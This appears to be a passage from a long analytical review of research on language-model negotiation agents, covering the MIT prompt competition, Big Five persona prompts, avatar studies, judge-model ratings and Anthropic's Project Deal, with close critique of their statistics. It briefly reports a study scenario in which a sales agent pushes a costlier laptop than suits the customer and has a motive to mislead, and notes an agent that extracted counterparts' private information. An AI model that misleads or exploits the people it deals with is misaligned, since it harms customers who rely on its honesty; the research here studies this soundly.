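Dominance mostly moved money from one side to the other. In the chair game, each extra point of dominance gained an agent $0.06 per negotiation and cost its counterpart $0.05.

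### Three criteria that mostly counted deals

Across all talks, warm agents also created more value, by 6.76 points per point of warmth in the job game and 10.43 in the rental game. Among completed deals alone, warmth had no clear effect on total value, so there is no evidence here that warm agents were better at finding trades between issues, such as a longer lease for a lower rent. Dominance lowered the total value of completed deals very slightly.

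Completed job contracts varied little in their combined value to the two sides, which averaged about 4,290 points with a standard deviation of only 87. An impasse was worth 1,000 points, or 500 to each side. An agent's average value created therefore depends almost entirely on its deal rate. At the lowest deal rate in the job game, 44%, the expected average is 0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000 = 2,448, and the lowest reported average is 2,457. At the highest rate, 84%, the expected average is 3,764, and the highest reported average is 3,772. The wide range in averages seems to reflect differences in how often agents failed to agree, although Vaccaro and colleagues read it as a sign of how much integrative skill matters.

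The counterparts' satisfaction followed the same pattern. Warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied over all talks mainly because fewer of their talks failed. When talks ended in a deal, the average satisfaction score was close to 5.7 in every game, whatever the agent's style, and an extra 50 points of warmth raised it by 0.02 at most. The overall averages imply that failed talks scored between about 2.3 and 3.4.

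These ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, so people may still care how an agent treats them. The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones. They took transcripts from a separate study in which people had rated their own negotiations, and had a model rate the same talks from each person's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.576 across 228 cases. That is a fairly strong correlation, but it could arise even if the model captured only large differences, such as the one between a deal and a failure. A person might see a bigger gap between a pleasant deal and an insulting one than GPT-4o-mini did.

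### What if an impasse had been worth more?

Warmth raised the deal rate but lowered the payoff per deal, so its overall advantage depends on what an agent gets when talks fail. In this competition, that was nothing in the price games and 500 points in the contract games.

Take two rental agents of equal dominance, one with a warmth of 25 and one with a warmth of 75. The published coefficients suggest deal rates of roughly 57% and 69% and average payoffs per deal of about 2,780 and 2,690 points. With the payoff formula p × v + (1 − p) × b, the results are:

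- cold agent: 0.57 × 2,780 + 0.43 × 500 ≈ 1,800
- warm agent: 0.69 × 2,690 + 0.31 × 500 ≈ 2,011

The gap of 211 is close to the 226 predicted by the regression over all talks. If an impasse had been worth nothing, the warm agent's lead would have grown to about 270. The two agents would have tied if an impasse had been worth about 2,300 points, or 84% of an average deal. The same calculation for the job contract gives about 1,870 points, or 87% of an average deal.

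The advantage of warmth therefore doesn't depend on the exact choice of 500. It would disappear only if the agent's alternative were almost as good as a deal. The calculation assumes that the agents would bargain the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful, because an agent with 2,000 points available elsewhere should hold out for better offers.

In the price games, a score of zero for no deal is harder to dispute, because the agent still had its BATNA. If an agent fails to sell a chair that the buyer would have taken for $80, its principal loses $40.

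How often talks fail without good reason matters more. Every impasse in the chair game was a mistake, because any price between $40 and $120 would have suited both sides. Agents still failed to agree in almost a third of their talks, so warmth had many failures to prevent. In the rental example, the cold agent's deals were worth about 2,280 points more than an impasse, and the warm agent's about 2,190. If the cold agent closed more than 96% of its talks, the warm agent couldn't match its average score even by closing every one.

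That threshold is relevant to newer models. The leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested in *TERMS-Bench* had deal rates near the maximum, although against a simulated counterpart. If two such models rarely fail to agree, warmth could do little to raise the deal rate, and the value that warm negotiators give up within deals might decide the result.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated badly. A small supplier bargaining with a large retailer may be in that position.

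### What the agents wrote

The prompts changed how the agents wrote. Vaccaro and colleagues counted language features in all the transcripts and related them to the same two scores. An agent with 50 more points of warmth asked about 0.2 more questions and expressed thanks about 0.15 more times per message. Its messages were also more positive and 2.5 words longer, compared with a baseline of about 35 words.

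Fifty more points of dominance reduced expressions of thanks by about the same 0.15 per message, while apologies were too rare to matter. The same increase made a negotiation about two messages longer, whereas warmth had no clear effect on length. Dominant agents also hedged slightly more, with words such as "maybe" and "I think", even though the researchers had treated hedging as a sign of low dominance.

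These counts don't show which habits led to deals. Asking questions could help because it uncovers what the other side wants, or because a message that ends with a question invites another reply instead of a refusal. A cold prompt could include either habit. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, on the blog of the negotiation software firm Pactum, a competitor says that many talks failed because the agents hadn't explored all the terms open to negotiation, which has little to do with tone.

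### The winning entries

The overall winner was an agent called NegoMate, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. NegoMate's prompt sets out a preparation routine that the model must complete before it bargains, and includes little about personality.

The routine has nine parts. The agent states its role, ranks its objectives, judges how much each item matters, sets an acceptable range and a walk-away point, considers what the other side probably wants and compares possible strategies. It then writes a short plan with an opening stance, main arguments, a schedule of concessions, a target, a bottom line and creative alternatives. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt keeps the reasoning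 hidden from the counterpart, and NegoMate is also told not to name a price first.

In a sample chair negotiation, NegoMate was the seller and planned to accept no less than $100. The shop would have paid it only $40, so the plan raised its reservation price by $60. The buyer opened at $80, and they settled at $100. The plan may have led to that price, but one transcript can't show that it did.

NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. Value created and satisfaction closely followed the deal rate, so NegoMate must have been very good at closing deals. In the contract games, a high deal rate alone could earn an agent the most points. An agent with the highest deal rate in the job game (84%) and average terms would have earned 0.84 × 2,145 + 0.16 × 500 ≈ 1,882 points, which equals the best average Vaccaro and colleagues report. In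 the rental game, the same calculation gives 2,445, against a best average of 2,460.

Good terms mattered more in the price games. An agent with the highest deal rate in the chair game would have averaged about $34 by splitting the $80 evenly, but the best agent averaged $49. One of the agents that claimed the most value got its counterparts to disclose private information and left them dissatisfied.

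MIT Sloan also singles out Therapist 2.0, the agent that scored high on both warmth and dominance, as effective at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and satisfying its counterparts. In its sample negotiation, it sold the chair with a small cushion for $126. The buyer could have bought a similar chair from the shop for $120, so it should have walked away unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to it. The seller claimed more than the entire $80 that sensible negotiators would have divided between them.

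### Was it the warmth?

Each entrant chose how warm to make an agent and wrote the rest of its prompt, so warmth was not randomly assigned. If people who wrote warm prompts also tended to give better advice about offers and concessions, their agents would have done better for that reason, and the difference would have appeared in the regression as an effect of warmth. The regression included only the two style scores and did not control for the prompt's length, clarity or procedures, or for the entrant's experience.

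Some cold prompts were plainly bad. The only instruction given to one agent, "Loser", was to "Be the worst negotiator possible". It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance. As a seller in the sample negotiation, it insisted on $200 for a chair that the buyer could get for $120, and the buyer left. A few entries like this would make cold agents look worse, although nobody who wanted a tough agent would use one.

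MIT Sloan says The Art of the Deal did poorly because other agents walked away rather than tolerate its tactics, but the published chair negotiation doesn't separate the effect of its rudeness from that of its price. As the seller, it opened by refusing to go below $150 and came down to $140. The buyer offered $125, which was more than the shop's price, and the seller called this too low. The buyer then went back to $120 and left to buy from the shop. The seller was rude throughout, but a polite seller who demanded $140 should have lost this buyer too.

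Therapist 2.0 also opened at about $150, but then lowered its asking price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126. It was also much friendlier than the other seller. The two sellers faced different buyers, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it shows why the data can't separate a warm manner from a willingness to concede.

The number of negotiations doesn't help with this problem. With 392 negotiations per agent in each final game, the researchers could measure each agent's average very accurately, but the comparison between warm and cold prompts rests on only 197 prompts in the final round and 254 in the preliminary round. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for repeated results from the same agents, which accounts for chance but not for other differences between the prompts. The two style scores also explained only about 1% or less of the variation in earnings between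 negotiations.

The competition didn't test how GPT-4o-mini bargains by default, because every prompt contained an entrant's advice and the standard preface told the model to forget what it knew about negotiation. The results compare warmer advice with colder advice, so they don't show whether a principal would benefit from adding "be warm" to a plain prompt.

### One small model on both sides

GPT-4o-mini played every agent, so the competition measured how the model reacts to itself. If it tends to leave when a message is hostile, cold agents will have more failed talks than they would against a model that tolerates hostility. The instructions also reminded agents that they could walk away, which may have made impasses more common. The researchers chose a model that follows prompts closely, so the effects of style could be smaller for a model that follows them loosely.

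GPT-4o-mini was also a weak negotiator. In the sample negotiation with Mr. Nice Guy, the seller asked for $100, and the buyer argued for a higher price, saying that a shop sold similar chairs for $120 and asking for something closer to that.

Such mistakes must have been common in the table game. Completed deals gave each side an average gain of about $50, so the two sides had about $100 to share. If no agent had bought or sold on terms worse than its alternative, every gain would have been between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation couldn't have been more than $50, but it was $63.

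A stronger model should make fewer of these errors, and it might also gain less from NegoMate's preparation. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to. The preparation could still help them by making them consider a walk-away point and plan their concessions every time, but the competition can't show how much of its benefit would remain.

### The comparison with Axelrod's tournament

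Vaccaro and colleagues modelled the competition on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Most of the successful strategies were "nice", meaning that they never defected first. MIT Sloan reports that Vaccaro sees a parallel between this result and the success of warm agents.

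The parallel with Axelrod's game is loose. Being nice in his game meant cooperating, whereas a warm agent can make an aggressive offer in friendly words, as Therapist 2.0 did. Axelrod's players also met the same opponent over many rounds, so a player who defected could expect retaliation, and cooperation could bring later gains. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a counterpart could punish a greedy or unpleasant agent mainly by walking away from the current talks, which meant losing its own share of the deal too.

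Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-shot negotiations is a limitation, and suggest that warmth could be more valuable, or need a different balance with dominance, when agents remember each other. A supplier's agent that got slightly worse terms this year might have easier talks next year, but the buyer's agent might equally learn that it can push the supplier's agent for more.

Results in both kinds of tournament also depend on who enters. In a round robin, each agent's results are averaged over all the other entries, and many of the agents in this one were quick to leave. The Art of the Deal could have finished much higher with the same prompt if its counterparts had nearly always stayed until they had a deal.

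## Personality-trait prompts, and how simulated results compare with people

Language models played both sides in the persona game and the MIT competition, so neither experiment shows how people would respond to the same agents. Other researchers use models as substitutes for people. They assign a psychological trait to a model, have it negotiate, and check whether the trait has the effect psychologists have found in people. A few have also compared the simulations with human participants in the same negotiation, and the results often differ.

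Most of these studies use the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes personality with five traits:

- Openness is imagination and interest in new ideas.
- Conscientiousness is orderliness and a sense of responsibility.
- Extraversion is sociability, talkativeness and assertiveness.
- Agreeableness is trust, generosity and concern for others.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to be tense and anxious.

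Negotiation researchers have studied agreeableness and extraversion more than other personality traits. *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?* (Huang and Hadfi, 2024) cites human studies in which both traits hurt negotiators in competitive bargaining and helped them in cooperative settings. The two traits overlap with the warmth and dominance scales described earlier but don't match them exactly.

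### From a trait to a prompt

Huang and Hadfi built their prompts from 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that psychologists have linked to the five traits. The pairs for agreeableness include generous and stingy, and trustful and distrustful. Each agent had one of six levels of each trait, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The software picked three adjectives per trait at random, added "very" for a strong level or "a bit" for a weak one, and shuffled all 15 into a single list. The prompt for a highly agreeable and slightly introverted seller might thus include "very generous", "very trustful" and "a bit silent", along with an instruction to reflect this personality when bargaining.

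Other prompts describe behaviour. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an introverted job candidate as someone who prefers to work alone, avoids social contact, may seem distant and is quiet enough to cause misunderstandings. The profile doesn't mention offers or concessions, so the model must infer how such a person would bargain. "Generous" and "stingy" are much closer to an instruction about price, so an agreeable seller in Huang and Hadfi's simulation may have a different goal as well as a different manner, like the altruistic persona in Jeon and colleagues' game.

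Trait prompts clearly change how models answer personality questionnaires. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment called PersonaLLM, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents matched their assigned profiles, with large effects on all five traits. Huang and Hadfi also gave their agents a personality test before the negotiations. But Han and colleagues' results suggest that passing such a test is weak evidence of how an agent will bargain.

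### Agreeable sellers and lower prices

Huang and Hadfi simulated 1,499 sales with GPT-4 on both sides, using 60 listings from a dataset of Craigslist bargaining. The seller's prompt gave a listing price and the buyer's gave a target price, but neither gave a limit. The researchers added the limits afterwards by assuming that the bargaining zone covered 70% of the distance between the two prices. With a target of $60 and a listing price of $100, for example, the zone would be $28 wide. They measured what share of its own range each side gained at the agreed price.

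The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between an agent's trait level and the result. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Measure | Agreeable seller | Agreeable buyer | Extraverted seller | Extraverted buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain from the price | −0.262* | −0.056* | −0.025 | +0.039 |
| Concession rate | +0.261* | +0.051* | +0.042 | −0.009 |
| Deal rate | +0.052* | +0.065* | +0.036 | +0.072* |
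| Rounds before a deal | −0.223* | −0.136* | −0.060* | −0.024 |

Agreeable sellers conceded more, settled sooner and got lower prices. They also closed slightly more deals. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same combination for warm agents. Extraversion had no detectable effect on price in either role.

Most of these effects are small. The largest correlation, −0.262, corresponds to about 7% of the variation in how sellers ranked. With 1,499 sales, even a correlation of 0.05 is statistically significant, although it corresponds to about 0.25% of the variation.

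Huang and Hadfi also report that agreeable sellers raised the "joint utility" of a deal, with a correlation of 0.118. This measure multiplies the two sides' gains, so it is highest when they split the gains evenly. Because the parties negotiated only over price, the higher joint utility reflects more even splits rather than more total value.

As in the persona game, the prompt mattered more for sellers than for buyers. The seller always opened with the same greeting, which included no price, so speaking first can't by itself explain the difference.

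A soft style may be a disadvantage only when the two sides are haggling over a single price. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) ran 1,500 simulations with agents assigned Big Five personality traits. Aggressive bargaining gained less, and agreements were more common, when the game was more complex and the two sides valued the issues differently.

### Avatars as personas

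In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used pictures instead of words. They generated 5,185 fantasy avatars and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate how aggressive each one looked on a scale of 1 to 7. The models' ratings correlated at 0.87 and 0.84 with the average ratings of ten people. Weapons, bared teeth and covered faces raised the scores, and smiles lowered them.

Each model then played the ultimatum game with one of the avatars as its appearance. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The scripted opponent accepted every proposal, offered an even split in the first two rounds and offered the model only a quarter in the last two.

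Models with more aggressive avatars demanded more. On average, GPT-4o and Haiku each proposed to keep about $63. Each extra point of aggressiveness raised that amount by $0.86 for GPT-4o and $1.66 for Haiku. Going from the mildest avatar to the most aggressive one therefore raised demands by about $5 for GPT-4o and $10 for Haiku.

The same avatars also made the models more willing to accept the unfair offer of a quarter. Each point raised the odds of acceptance by about 44% for GPT-4o and 12% for Haiku. Sun and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment on people with avatars. The models' offers matched the human pattern, but their acceptances showed the opposite pattern.

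In a second experiment, two copies of the same model played each other, and each saw both avatars. GPT-4o with the mildest avatar asked for $57 against an equally mild opponent and $52 against the most aggressive one. With the most aggressive avatar, it asked for $69 against the mildest opponent and $64 against an equally aggressive one. Haiku's offers mostly depended on its own avatar, though the opponent's avatar began to matter after a rejection.

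In this experiment, unlike the first, GPT-4o held out for larger offers when its own avatar was aggressive. A persona's effect on acceptance may therefore depend on whether the opponent follows a script, and it would be risky to infer that effect from how the persona changes the offers a model makes.

### Ratings by a judging model

The studies by Huang and Hadfi and by Sun and colleagues measured prices, offers and acceptances. Several later studies instead have a language model read the transcript and score the negotiators. Many of them use Sotopia, a simulator that gives each agent a character, a private goal and a scenario. Its judging model scores seven aspects of each agent's performance, including goal completion (0 to 10), believability (0 to 10) and financial benefit (−5 to 5).

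In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents bargain over ten Craigslist items. One was a television listed at $349, with a target price of $152 for the buyer and $172.50 for the seller. The prompts described a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

The researchers analysed the results with causal discovery software, which takes a table where each row is a negotiation and each column is a variable, such as an agent's extraversion, its use of hopeful language or its goal score. The software searches for a network of weighted arrows between the variables that fits the data and contains no loops. If extraverts score higher on their goals, for instance, it might draw an arrow directly from extraversion to the goal score, or link the two through hopeful language. The researchers then used a second method to estimate the average difference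 in each outcome between negotiations with and without a given trait setting.

The researchers assigned the traits, so comparing averages would also have shown each trait's overall effect. The arrows from one outcome to another are less certain because the researchers did not assign the amount of hopeful language.

Higher levels of agreeableness, extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were associated with higher scores, and higher neuroticism with lower ones. The traits had significant effects on believability, goal completion, knowledge gained and the overall score, but not on the rating of financial benefit. The effects on believability were the most consistent, and those on knowledge gained the least. Cohen and colleagues show effect sizes as arrow weights in charts, which don't convert into dollars.

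These results seem to favour agreeable negotiators, but Huang and Hadfi found that agreeable sellers got lower prices for similar goods. Both can be true if the judging model gives cooperative conversations higher scores. Believability also includes how well an agent's behaviour fits its profile, and a talkative character may be easier to recognise in a transcript than a quiet one.

The traits also changed the agents' wording. Extraversion had the largest effects on emotional language, such as expressions of hope, anxiety or annoyance. So a trait can be obvious in the messages and influence the judge without clearly affecting the financial result.

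The second experiment produced 1,280 transcripts of job negotiations between an AI hiring manager and a simulated candidate, both played by GPT-4o. Cohen and colleagues varied the candidate's agreeableness and extraversion and the manager's transparency, competence and adaptability. All three manager traits made the two sides engage more with each other's arguments and share the speaking time more evenly. But they hardly affected the candidate's emotional language or its answers to a questionnaire afterwards, which depended much more on the candidate's own personality.

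Cohen and colleagues concluded from this that designers of AI agents for defence should focus more on adapting to the user's personality than on technical improvements. They assumed that real users would behave like the simulated candidates.

Even an apparently objective score can be unreliable when a model assigns it. *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run of this job negotiation, in which salary and start date were together worth up to 8,400 points. Highly agreeable candidates made a deal in 95% of the talks and averaged 5,228 points. Disagreeable candidates never made a deal but still averaged 4,180 points, almost exactly half the maximum. The judge may therefore have scored failed talks as even splits, and the price averages in the persona game may have the same problem. Software could have calculated the points directly from the agreed salary and date.

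### Matched disputes between people and between models

Huang and Hadfi compared their results with published findings about people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* by giving models the same dispute that people had negotiated. They used 248 recorded disputes in which people played the buyer and seller of a sports jersey and argued over a refund, negative reviews and an apology. They then simulated the dispute with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using Huang and Hadfi's adjective prompts and personality profiles drawn from the same distribution as the human ones.

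Agreeable agents got lower scores with all three models. No trait predicted the score among people. The human sample could have missed a small effect, but the Claude and Gemini simulations had only 250 dialogues each and still showed a clear effect. Part of the gap may be because a questionnaire probably measures a person's personality less exactly than a prompt sets an agent's.

Part of this effect may also come from how the simulation was set up. Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents value the apology more, because agreeable people in their data did. Each side's score depended on what it valued, so some of the difference in scores could come from these priorities rather than from softer bargaining.

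Neuroticism mattered more for the human negotiators. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and people who faced a neurotic partner were more likely to accept one. None of the three models reproduced this pattern. The human and simulated results partly agreed on extraversion. Extraverted people made more threats and appeals to rules, and so did extraverted agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

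Whatever personality they were assigned, the models also bargained differently from people. People spent much of the early conversation establishing the facts, while the models tended to go straight to proposals and started conceding sooner.

### Hiring talks with 290 people

In the dispute study, people negotiated with people and models with models. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) paired people with an AI agent. They first ran 2,000 simulations with GPT-4o on both sides, then had 290 people recruited online take over the role of the simulated human.

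The AI agent had the same settings in both parts. By default, it was high in transparency, warmth, expertise, adaptability and theory of mind (the ability to infer what the other side thinks), and the researchers lowered one trait at a time. Prompts controlled every trait except transparency. When transparency was high, the software sometimes showed the other side the agent's private reasoning.

Two scenarios were hiring negotiations over salary and a start date. In the first, one side lost a point for every point the other gained. In the second, the manager gained 600 points for each two-week delay in the start date and the candidate lost only 200, so both could benefit from a trade. A judging model again assigned the points.

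| What varied | Simulated candidates | Human candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's extraversion | More points | More points |
| Candidate's agreeableness | Fewer points | Little effect |
| AI manager's transparency | Little effect | Fewer points in the first scenario, more in the second |

The results of the simulations and the experiment with people matched most clearly on extraversion. Otherwise, the candidate's personality mattered most in the simulations, while the AI manager's characteristics, especially transparency, mattered most in the experiment with people. The earlier advice to concentrate on the user's personality therefore looks doubtful.

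Results for agreeableness differ even between simulations. Agreeable candidates made more deals and scored more points in Zhou and colleagues' version of the game, but made fewer deals and scored fewer points in the first scenario of the 2026 study, which had the same kind of opposed payoffs.

The other three scenarios gave the AI agent a reason to hide something. In one, a sales agent knew that a mid-priced laptop suited the customer but aimed to sell a more expensive one. Transparency lowered the judge's ratings of truthfulness, information gained and financial benefit when the customers were simulated, but raised all three when they were human. The human customers themselves, however, rated the transparent agent as less truthful, perhaps because its reasoning revealed a motive to mislead them.

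The simulated and human results were closer in another of these scenarios, where transparency helped the parties achieve their goals in both. Even there, transparency lowered people's ratings of the agent's truthfulness.

### Why the human results are less certain than they look

The evidence that agreeableness hardly mattered among people is weak because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on it. Four of those 25 were in one hiring scenario and five were in the other.

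The assigned traits were also more extreme than real ones. A simulated introvert's profile described little except introversion, but the researchers divided the human participants at the midpoint of the questionnaire scale, so an introvert who scored just below it might barely differ from an extravert who scored just above it. Models may also exaggerate psychological effects more generally. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychological experiments in which models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people.

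The effects of the AI agent's characteristics are uncertain too. Each scenario had 58 participants, about 12 in each of five settings. Reliably detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups normally takes about 64 people in each. Transparency affected points in opposite directions in the two hiring scenarios, but this could be due to chance because the method doesn't test whether individual effects are statistically significant.

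The published prompts also contain errors. In the hiring scenario that allowed a trade, the manager's prompt lists a June 15 start date as worth 6,000 points instead of 600, which makes it the manager's best date by far. If the simulations used this text, the manager had little reason to look for the intended trade.

### What a simulation can stand in for

These problems matter less to someone whose agent will bargain with other agents. Huang and Hadfi studied that situation, with two models negotiating over a price, so their result is direct evidence about GPT-4 sellers even if human sellers behave differently. The main uncertainty is whether newer models respond to the same adjectives in the same way.

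If the agent will deal with people, simulated counterparts can help find prompts that fail badly or produce impossible offers, but they are a poor basis for choosing between a warm and a cold persona. In one of the scenarios with something to conceal, a warmer AI agent got better marks from the judging model, but human participants rated it less truthful and felt less successful themselves. In the hiring scenario that allowed a trade, warmth improved people's ratings. A study with only simulated people and a judging model would have missed the negative reaction in the first scenario.

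## Anthropic's staff market: tough and friendly instructions with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where people received the goods their agents bought, unlike in the experiments so far. For a week in December 2025, the company's language model, Claude, bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office, who then met to hand over what their agents had sold. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, while a stronger model got better prices. The evidence for the stronger model's advantage is fairly good, but the evidence that instructions made no difference is much weaker.

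### How the market worked

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into a system prompt for that person's agent. One participant, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Another, Brian, wanted his agent to bargain hard and start with very low offers.

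The agents traded in channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The software went through the agents in random order, and each could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. The owners couldn't step in or veto a deal. Each agent had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave its owner a gift card for that amount, plus whatever the agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

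Four copies of the market ran at the same time with the same participants. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the 186 deals in Run A were honoured, but the participants didn't know which run was real until they had completed a survey about all four.

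The four runs produced 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and an average of $20.05. Each run had about 575 items for sale, so roughly a third of them sold. In Run A, the average participant took part in five or six deals as a buyer or seller.

The researchers assigned the models at random, so they could compare the same person, or even the same object, under Opus and under Haiku. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four runs, so the estimated effect of an aggressive instruction comes from comparing different people who were selling different things.

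### The estimates side by side

Anthropic had Claude read the interview transcripts to identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Claude classified about 41% of participants, roughly 28 people, as aggressive. The other 41 or so people included some, like Mark, who asked for friendliness and others who had no particular style in mind. Because the comparison is between aggressive agents and this mixed group, it can't show what a friendly instruction did, or how far either kind of instruction moved an agent from its default.

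The 95% intervals in the table are rough ones, calculated from the estimate and p-value that the article gives for each effect. For aggressive buyers, the estimate is +$0.56 and the p-value is 0.778, which puts the estimate about 0.28 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore 0.56 / 0.28, or about $2. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about −$3.3 to +$4.5.

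| Effect | Estimate | p-value | Rough 95% interval (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sale, aggressive seller | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Chance of sale, Opus seller | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Price received, aggressive seller* | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.8 to +$2.7 |
| Price received, Opus seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.3 to +$5.1 |
| Price paid, aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.3 to +$4.5 |
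| Price paid, Opus buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.4 to −$0.5 |

*After allowing for the seller's asking price.

The two model effects on price are each about an eighth of the average price. Similarly, for the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant had five or six.

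The model effects are estimated only from completed deals. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate what it gained by bargaining. Choosing better trading partners would also benefit a principal, but it is a different skill from haggling.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

The interval for aggressive buyers runs from a saving of $3.3 to an extra cost of $4.5. A buyer with Opus, the stronger model, saved $2.45, so the data can't rule out that telling an agent to be aggressive saved a buyer at least that much.

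The null result for buyers is weak evidence that aggressive instructions don't save them money. If the instructions had really saved buyers $2.45, a study with this margin of error would have found a statistically significant effect less than one time in four. The true saving would have to be about $5.60, more than a quarter of the average price, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

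The margin may be too narrow. Deals by the same seller tend to resemble each other, and so do deals by the same buyer, but the calculation for buyers accounts only for the first. The instruction applies to the buyer, who usually makes several deals, so 20 purchases by four aggressive buyers provide less evidence than 20 purchases by 20 aggressive buyers.

The buyer estimate also depends on which items buyers chose, as well as how they bargained, because it compares what different buyers paid the same seller, but not for the same item. If an aggressive buyer takes a seller's snowboard and another buyer takes the same seller's mug, the regression counts the difference in price against the aggressive buyer. This may average out across many purchases, but with goods this varied it adds a lot of noise.

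The null result is more informative for sellers. The upper end of the interval, +$2.7, is about the same as the estimated benefit of Opus. The study would probably have detected an effect that large from aggressive instructions, given its margin of error. A gain of $1 or $2 on an average price of $20 is still quite possible, and many owners would consider that worth adding one line of text.

The estimated effect on the chance of a sale is 5.2 percentage points for an aggressive instruction and 6.6 for the stronger model, and neither is statistically significant. The estimates differ mainly in their standard errors. The one for the instruction is nearly twice as large because that estimate compares different sellers. These results are not evidence that the model mattered and the instruction didn't.

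Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered "much more" than prompting. Testing this requires comparing the two effects directly, because one can be significant and the other not even when the gap between them is due to chance. The model effect is larger than the prompting effect by $1.73 for sellers (standard error about $1.50) and by about $3 for buyers (standard error about $2.20). If the estimates are independent and the true effects are equal, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 25% of the time for sellers and 18% for buyers. The results therefore lean towards the model in both roles but don't establish that it mattered more. Anthropic also describes its finding as somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

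### The cowboy who wanted a bike

The instructions clearly changed what the agents wrote. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated, very dramatic cowboy down on his luck. The agent wrote of tipping its dusty hat and staring into the sunset, and advertised for a bike as a weary man's last hope.

Another agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repairs. The cowboy wiped away a tear, described his long walk along dusty trails and offered $55. The seller suggested $65, and the cowboy took off his hat and accepted. Apart from the role-play, this was an ordinary negotiation in which the buyer started about $20 below the asking price and the two sides split the difference.

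The cowboy also made the mistake of advertising that it had up to $100 to spend, so its later claim to be a humble cowpoke without much money was not very convincing.

In another run, the same buyer bought the same bike from the same seller for $38. Haiku represented the seller in that deal, and Opus did in the $65 deal. Rowan's instructions were the same both times, so they can't explain the $27 difference. But one pair of deals isn't enough to tell how much of the difference was due to the seller's model.

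Anthropic uses the cowboy as evidence that aggressive instructions failed for some reason other than agents ignoring them. But Rowan's cowboy instruction was about wording and didn't require any particular offer, while Brian's also called for very low first offers. An agent could talk like a cowboy as told and still open higher than Brian wanted. Checking whether agents followed instructions like Brian's would require comparing the first offers of aggressive buyers with those of other buyers for similar goods. The article reports sales and prices by type of instruction but not first offers.

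If aggressive agents opened lower and still paid the same, toughness failed as a tactic in this market. But if they opened at the same price and only sounded tougher, the tactic was never tried, and instructing them to open at a specific price might still work.

### Is a high asking price part of being tough?

Before any adjustment, aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other people's, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052). But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to these higher asking prices, and the difference falls to $0.95 after adjusting for them.

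Whether the adjustment is right depends on why the asking prices were higher. People with more valuable things may both ask for more money and want their agents to bargain hard. The value of the goods is then a confounder, which affects both the instruction and the price, and the researchers have to remove its influence. But a tough person may also ask more for the same object. The higher asking price is then part of how toughness raises the final price, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

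Anthropic made the adjustment by measuring how much of the spread between the owner's minimum and asking price each seller captured:

captured share = (sale price − minimum price) / (asking price − minimum price)

Suppose a friendly owner asks $40 for a lamp, would accept $20 and gets $30. The captured share is $10 of the $20 between the lowest acceptable price and the asking price, or 50%. A tough owner of an identical lamp would also accept $20 but asks $60 and gets $40. The share is $20 of $40, again 50%. By this measure toughness had no effect, yet the tough owner got $10 more.

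Now suppose the second owner has a better lamp, with a minimum of $40 and an asking price of $60, and sells it for $50. The share is still 50%, and this time the measure is right, because the extra money came from the lamp. Since the captured share is 50% in both cases, we can't distinguish them from the share alone.

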